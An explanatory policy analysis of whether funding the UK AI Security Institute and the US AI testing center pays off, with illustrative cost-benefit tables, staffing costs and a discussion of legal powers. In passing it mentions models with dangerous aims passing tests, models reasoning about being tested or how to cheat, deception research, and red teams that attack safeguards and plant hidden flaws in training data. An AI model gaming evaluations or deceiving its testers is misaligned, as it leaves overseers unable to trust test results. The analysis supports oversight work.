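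Tests can also cause accidents directly, as the UK institute's did in July 2026. A full estimate would subtract the damage such accidents are expected to cause and the value of the work the institute's staff would have done elsewhere. Some of the UK institute's testers, for example, might otherwise have made models safer inside an AI company.

### Easy, hard and very hard worlds

Supporters of an institute can argue that it is worth funding no matter how hard it is to make AI safe. An analyst can test this claim by running the chain with different numbers for each level of difficulty. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

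| | Easy | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Institute finds what others miss | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Finding changes a decision | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of harm avoided | 90% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Benefit to Britain a year | £14 million | £625 million | £8 million |

The institute is worth its £60 million only in the moderately hard case. In the easy case, the institute has little danger left to remove, and in the very hard case, the developer that receives a warning has no fix that works.

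A government doesn't know which of these cases it faces, so it should average the benefit across them. If all three are equally likely, the average benefit is £216 million a year. Even if the moderately hard case has only an 8% chance and the other two are equally likely, the institute breaks even. So it can be worth funding even if it wouldn't be worth its cost in every case.

The low values for the easy and very hard cases can be disputed. A model that does exactly what its user wants can still help a terrorist, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger of misuse. If misuse raised the yearly chance of disaster in the easy case to 0.01%, the institute's work in that case would be worth £141 million.

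In the very hard case, the most useful response to a warning might be to stop building more capable models. Stopping would not require a repair, but governments would have to believe the warning and act together. If the chance of their doing so raised the share of harm avoided from 0.1% to 1%, the benefit would be £78 million. An institute's value to a pessimist therefore depends largely on whether governments could ever agree to stop.

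False comfort would also do the most damage in the very hard case, because capable models with dangerous aims would be good at passing tests. If reassurance from the institute increased the 1% yearly risk by one part in 10,000, it would do £156 million of harm a year, about 20 times the benefit in the table. If the three cases were equally likely, the average benefit would still be £164 million a year and the institute would still be worth funding. But someone who gave the very hard case an 80% chance, and the others 10% each, would estimate that the institute did £55 million of harm a year on top of its cost. A pessimist about AI can therefore coherently oppose an institute, though no one has measured an effect that small in either direction.

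### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

The American threshold of 3 in a billion is so low that almost any office with a story about preventing extinction could claim to meet it, even a department for monitoring hostile aliens. An argument that works equally well for every request doesn't help a government choose between them. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can always promise a larger reward to make up for it.

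Part of the reply is that a small effect on a large risk is different from a large effect on a tiny one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the limits that other industries use. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The illustrative 0.1% chance of an AI disaster is ten times the unacceptable level, so someone who accepts that estimate isn't worrying about a far-fetched risk. Only the institute's effect on the risk is tiny, and the same is true of most individual safety inspections. The reply fails for someone who puts the chance of disaster below 1 in a million.

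It also doesn't show that the institute has any effect. One rough check is to credit the institute with a share of whatever risk reduction the whole field achieves, in proportion to its spending. The UK institute's $80 million is about 4% of the combined total of its own budget, the US center's budget and the $1.85 billion that private funders expect to give in 2026. On this basis, the UK institute breaks even if all this work together removes about a hundredth of a 0.1% yearly risk. Including the companies' own safety spending would reduce the institute's share, so the combined work would have to remove more risk for the institute to break even. Someone who thinks the whole field achieves less than this should also doubt that the institute breaks even, unless there is reason to think it unusually effective.

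A better estimate counts only the kinds of disaster that have happened before. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and note that pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, a risk of roughly 1% a year. On those figures, the US center would pay for itself if it reduced that risk by one part in 16,000.

The test is harder for the UK institute. Britain recorded roughly 230,000 deaths from Covid-19, a loss of about £520 billion at HSE's figure, excluding economic damage. The institute would have to prevent about one such pandemic in 87. But it works only on pandemics that AI helps to cause. If those were a tenth of all such pandemics, it would have to prevent about one in nine of them. The target would be higher if the calculation used years of life lost, because many of the people who died were old.

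Cyberattacks offer a similar comparison. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion (£7.5 billion) of damage worldwide, according to an American government estimate. If attacks on that scale came once a decade, the UK institute would break even by preventing one in 12, provided Britain counted other countries' losses as well as its own. These targets are demanding, but people can use evidence to debate them, which they can't do with the figure of 4 in ten million. But the method leaves out loss of control over AI, which has no track record and is one of the main reasons for having an institute.

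For that danger, a government can set milestones in advance and revise its estimate as results come in. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions alone. They recommend that companies rely mainly on limits on a model's capabilities, which testers can measure. They also warn that companies judged against a risk limit have a reason to produce low estimates. An institute whose budget rises with the danger has a reason to produce high ones, so someone else should check its figures.

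Two of the numbers in the chain can be measured. A company could give testers models with planted flaws, without telling them what the flaws were. If the testers found 2 of 20 such flaws, a clean result from them would deserve little weight. Finding 18 would be encouraging, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

Auditors could also follow 40 of the institute's findings to see whether each one changed anyone's decision. If four did, the rate would match the 10% in the illustrative case. If none did, the true rate would probably be below about 7%, and the UK institute would no longer break even with the other illustrative numbers unchanged.

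## What would more funding buy?

NIST forecasts that an extra $16 million a year would pay for 34 more posts at the US center and at least double the number of test reports it publishes. The British government gave no similar breakdown when it announced an extra £120 million for its institute. More funding can buy either body more staff, computing and wider coverage, but it can't give them the right to test unreleased models or the power to stop a release. The UK institute probably needs those powers more than money, while the US center is short of both.

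### What staff and tests cost

The British salary in the table comes from the AI Security Institute's job advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026, and the American one from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

| Item | Rough price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Senior specialist, UK institute | £145,000 ($194,000) a year | Top advertised salary |
| Senior specialist, US center | $169,000 a year | Budgeted salary for 2027 |
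| Researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic | $300,000 to $450,000 a year, plus shares | Typical adverts in 2025 |
| Team of eight for one risk area | $4 million to $6 million a year | Estimate, including overheads |
| Computing for one thorough evaluation | $85,000 to $850,000 | Estimate |
| Secure office for 30 people | $5 million, once | Estimate |
| Research grant | $270,000 to $600,000 | British grant programmes |

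Nearly half of the top salary at the British institute is a "technical allowance", which lets it pay more than the normal civil service scale. The institute also pays more than some other public research bodies. In 2026, for example, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post that involved security vetting at £70,179 to £85,000.

The AI Security Institute's pay isn't keeping up with AI companies' pay. Its advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, listed a top salary of £145,000. By September the institute had raised base pay at that level by 4% but cut the allowance by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. Giving 100 technical staff another £150,000 each would cost £15 million a year, a quarter of the institute's budget, and would bring many of them close to company salaries, excluding shares.

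Salaries are a small part of what a team costs. Each post NIST has planned at the US center would cost about $520,000 a year, including benefits, equipment, contracts and other overheads. The UK institute spends up to £600,000 ($800,000) a year per technical employee, but that figure includes its grants. A team of eight would cost about $4.2 million a year at the US rate and up to $6.4 million at the UK rate.

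The Misuse Red Team's advert gives the clearest picture of what such a team does all year. Its members build software that attacks a model's safeguards automatically and study how an attacker could plant a hidden flaw in training data. They also work on ways to spot someone who is developing an attack over many separate conversations. The team is only one part of the institute's red team, the staff who attack models to find their weaknesses, and its work doesn't cover whether a model would deceive its operator.

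The computing estimate starts from the UK institute's simulated network attack, which costs about $85 a run with Anthropic's models. Fifty tests of that length, with 20 attempts at each, would cost $85,000. Giving the model ten times as long on every attempt would raise the bill to $850,000. Building the tests would cost much more than running them. If each took a specialist three months, 50 tests would cost $6.5 million at the American rate.

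Covering another danger costs far more than running an existing test on another model. Reusing tests saves money only for a while, because models learn to solve them and testers then have to build harder ones.

The price of a secure office is based on 5,000 square feet at $1,000 a square foot. Laboratories cost far more. The British government's share alone of the AI Biosecurity Lab is £100 million, according to HM Treasury. An institute can avoid some of this cost by borrowing rooms and equipment from defence or weapons laboratories.

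### What the American request lists

NIST asked Congress for $17.0 million more for AI in fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, divides this into $16.05 million for new work at the US center and $0.95 million for adjustments to the existing AI budget. The adjustments probably explain why the center's proposed total is $27 million in NIST's budget submission but $28 million in Gates and Szakal.

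The 34 posts are:

- 14 research and evaluation scientists and engineers
- eight computer, data and IT specialists
- two specialists in offensive cyber work
- two physical scientists
- two general technical staff
- one standards specialist
- five managers and support staff

About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, to learn what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". That goal has little to do with preventing a catastrophe, so only part of the increase would work as insurance.

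Pay and benefits account for $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. NIST assumes that the posts will be empty for a quarter of the first year on average. Contracts and other outside services account for $5.7 million, and most of the rest is for equipment, supplies and utilities. Only $829,000 is for grants, enough for three of the largest awards from Britain's Challenge Fund. NIST also plans to follow new federal rules that would prevent researchers from using grant money to publish their results unless a law required publication or an agency had approved it in advance.

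NIST forecasts how many reports on frontier models the center would publish:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 to 2031, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of each extra report | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | $2.3 million |

The last row divides the $16.05 million by the number of extra reports. From 2029, each extra report would cost about as much as the $2.2 million average for the reports the center would publish anyway with its existing $11 million. NIST therefore expects no fall in returns at this scale, at least as measured by the number of reports.

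The forecast is weak evidence of value. NIST was asking for the money, so it had a reason to be optimistic, and a report on a minor model counts as much as one on the most dangerous model. More importantly, the center has since stopped publishing its safety reports, so the public may never see the extra ones.

### What $20 million or $100 million could staff

When the House Science Committee debated the center's funding in June 2026, nobody presented a staffing plan for either $20 million or $100 million a year. The table is an estimate of what each sum could support, based on NIST's $520,000 per post.

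| Annual budget | Posts | One way to use them |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 19 | Two small testing teams and a few standards staff |
| $20 million | 38 | Three testing teams of eight, with 14 people for standards, engineering and management |
| $100 million | 192 | Twelve testing teams of eight, with 96 people for research, standards, engineering and management |

A center with $100 million might do better to hire fewer people. It could spend $52 million on 100 posts, $20 million on computing, $16 million on grants and $12 million on secure facilities. This would let it run larger experiments and pay universities to study questions that testing teams don't have time for.

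Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, admitted that nobody yet knew the right sum, but he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the whole House, Roll Call reported. Part of the uncertainty is over the center's duties. On the same day, the committee approved bills that would give NIST at least five more AI-related tasks, including tracking flaws in AI systems, setting standards for identifying the source of digital content, and improving measurements of data centers' energy and water use. NIST could give some of this work to other offices, but if the center took it on, part of any increase would pay for new duties instead of better testing.

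A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would leave the center with even fewer staff per task. It lists 17 functions. Some are close to the center's present work, such as attacking models to find weaknesses and studying safeguards against chemical and biological threats. Others include keeping a list of occupations that need AI training and studying how the government could use AI against fraud. If a center with a $20 million budget divided its staff equally among the functions, each would have about two people.

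### Britain's £120 million

The Treasury has said only that the UK institute's extra money is for testing, research and technical standards. It hasn't divided the money between these tasks or said how many people the institute will hire.

At £600,000 a year per technical employee, £120 million would support about 50 more people for four years or 100 more for two. The institute could instead spend £15 million a year on higher pay for four years and have £60 million left. The better choice depends on whether it has trouble attracting good applicants or has plenty of them and too few posts. Resignation rates and the share of job offers that candidates turn down would help settle this, and the institute could publish both without revealing anything sensitive.

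### Who wants the US center to grow

The groups that want more money for the center have different reasons. Besides ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, the signatories of its letter to Congress included:

- the business software company Workday and a software trade association, whose members would find it easier to sell AI products if customers trusted them
- Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks and could gain customers from new federal standards
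- FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, as well as Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, all of which could compete for grants or contracts
- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants stronger protection against catastrophic risks

OpenAI has also called for more funding and support for the center, according to ABC News. It already gives the center its models voluntarily, so a better-funded center would give it more free testing. OpenAI could also point to a strong federal tester when arguing against separate state rules. In June, Obernolte was working on a draft law that would have made the center permanent and overridden many state AI laws.

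These interests don't make the case for funding wrong, but they do make the agreement of so many organisations weaker evidence for it, because a trade association and a safety campaign can both support a larger center while expecting it to do different things. Neither the ARI letter nor OpenAI's reported appeal gives Congress an estimate of how much funding would be enough.

### Where returns fall

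Testers usually find a product's easiest flaws in the first month. If a product has 40 flaws and testers find half of the remaining ones each month, they find 20 in the first month, 10 in the second and five in the third. A British team of eight costs up to £400,000 a month. At that rate, each flaw costs £20,000 to find in the first month, £40,000 in the second and £80,000 in the third. Moving the team to a similar untested product after the first month would return the cost to £20,000 per flaw.

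By this reasoning, extra money does most good when it pays for examining dangers, companies or kinds of product that nobody has examined yet. Another cyber specialist adds less to an institute that has 20 than to one that has two. The US center's request would add two people with offensive cyber skills in their job titles, which suggests that the center would still gain a lot from each extra specialist.

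The number of flaws fixed can be a misleading measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one way past a model's safeguards. A company that has fixed 35 of 40 flaws may still be nearly as exposed as before. In that case, the last five repairs reduce risk more than the first 35, and stopping early wastes much of the earlier spending. Thorough testing is best for the few models that could do the most damage, and a quick check is enough for models that could do far less.

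Returns also fall when a budget grows faster than an institute can hire. The UK institute is three years old and has just over 100 technical staff. A US center with $100 million would need to recruit on a similar or larger scale, and would compete for staff with that institute and with companies that pay twice as much. If Congress provided the whole sum in one year, the center would probably spend much of it on contractors or leave it unspent. Raising the budget in steps would waste less, as long as Congress committed to the later steps early enough for the center to offer permanent jobs.

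### Limits that money doesn't remove

Higher pay helps only if the law lets an institute hire the people it attracts. Obernolte's bill would cap the number of technical experts at the US center, although a section of the Senate bill would expand NIST's authority to hire them. Under a cap, a larger budget would pay for more computers and contracts, but not for more of the specialists who can interpret the results.

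Security clearance shrinks the pool of candidates further. The AI Security Institute's advert for a *Research Scientist* on its chemical and biological team required candidates to be able to pass "developed vetting", a high level of British clearance largely restricted to UK nationals, and a larger salary can't make a foreign biologist eligible. Many of the institute's other jobs are open to people of any nationality, so it can expand its work on safeguards or deception more easily than its work on weapons.

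Access to models depends mainly on the companies. The UK institute tells applicants that it has unreleased models from several companies and "unique access" to records of their models' reasoning. Those records help testers spot reasoning about being tested or about how to cheat. But funding does not entitle the institute to the records, and a company can stop providing them. The Senate bill would not guarantee the US center access either, because it would have the center assess AI systems using public information or whatever companies volunteer.

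More money can make independence harder to keep. If the White House brings in the center's senior officials, as Reuters reported it might, being closer to the President could help the center gain funding. But if its budget depended on the President's favour, its staff would have a reason to avoid findings that embarrassed the administration. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy. Fixed terms for the center's leaders and a legal duty to publish would protect that independence better than a larger budget.

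### Is money the main limit?

One argument that money is the main limit is the center's small size. With $10 million, it can afford about 19 posts at NIST's cost per post, to cover risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons, Chinese models and loss of control. Obernolte thought even $20 million was too little. A legal right to examine every new model would be of little use if the center lacked the staff to do it.

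The opposing view is that institutes already find more problems than they can get anyone to act on. The UK institute has "priority access to top models", but it can't compel a company to submit a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. On this view, a larger budget would mostly produce more warnings that companies can ignore.

The illustrative estimate that the UK institute's work is worth £78 million a year to Britain as insurance can be used to show how money and powers interact. The effects of the changes below are guesses, as are the figures behind that estimate.

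| Change | Extra cost | Extra benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Double the budget, so that the chance of finding what others miss rises from 5% to 7% | £60 million | £31 million |
| Add a power to delay releases, so that the chance a finding changes a decision rises from 10% to 20% | Not included | £78 million |
| Double the budget once the power exists | £60 million | £62 million |

On these numbers, doubling the budget isn't worth the cost without the new legal power and barely breaks even with it. If the power doubles the chance that a finding changes a decision, it also doubles the value of each extra tester. Britain would do better to give the institute legal powers first and then expand it.

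Such a power has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Delays would keep useful products from customers, and companies might share less with testers who could use the information against them. American companies could release a model everywhere except Britain. A narrower right to examine models and see the developer's own test results would avoid most of these problems, but it would do less to change decisions.

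The same figures can't be used to answer the question for the US center, because it is much smaller and the US government has already shown that it can take models off the market. A good test by the center could therefore lead to action even if the center gets no new powers. The center doesn't have enough staff, stable leadership or permission to publish. Congress can pay for more staff, but money alone won't provide the other two.

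### Another $10 million for Washington or London

An extra $10 million a year would double the US center's budget and pay for about 19 posts. At the UK institute, the same sum, about £7.5 million, would increase the budget by 12% and pay for about 12 technical staff.

If an institute had to quadruple its budget to double what it achieves, the extra $10 million would achieve about 2.4 times as much at the US center as at the UK institute. This assumes that the two would achieve the same with equal budgets, which they may not. The UK institute has an established staff and more published research, and it has not had the center's recent turnover in leadership. If those advantages let it achieve more than 2.4 times as much as the US center would with the same budget, the extra money would achieve more at the UK institute.

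The strongest reason to choose the US center is that it can do work others can't. It can use classified US information about nuclear and biological weapons, and it is close to both AI companies and the officials with power over them. Money for classified tests of weapons risks would therefore probably achieve more there than in Britain. Britain is probably the better place to fund open research on deception or on models that detect when they are being tested, at least until the US center has a permanent director and publishes again.

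### When two countries test the same model

Testing a model twice is useful if the second institute might catch what the first one missed. If each of two institutes catches 60% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If they use the same test in the same way, they make the same mistakes and still catch only 60%. The second institute then only confirms that the first one ran the test properly.

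Countries waste effort when they build the same thing separately. Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, is free, so a new institute that wrote its own would spend years of staff time on a problem Britain has largely solved. The British and American bodies avoided some of this waste by assessing Kimi K3 jointly. The Senate bill would also have the US center coordinate with allies on building facilities for testing models and on attacking models to find weaknesses.

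A separate check is worth more when people have reason to distrust the original result. China could dismiss an American report on a Chinese model as propaganda, but that would be harder if testers in Singapore or France reached the same conclusion. British consumers might also want more than an American agency's assurance that an American product is safe.

Having two institutes also limits the damage from political interference. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold models from Britain, but American agencies could still examine them. The UK institute continued to publish after the US center stopped publishing its safety reports. A single shared institute would have been cheaper, but one government's decision could have cut off both the testing and the reports.

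Smaller countries such as Japan or South Korea could add more by checking whether safeguards that work in English also work in Japanese or Korean, and by testing AI in industries where they have special expertise, than by copying the main British and American tests. They could still repeat a sample of other institutes' tests, which is cheap once those tests have been shared. Ten runs of the simulated network attack, for example, cost about $850.
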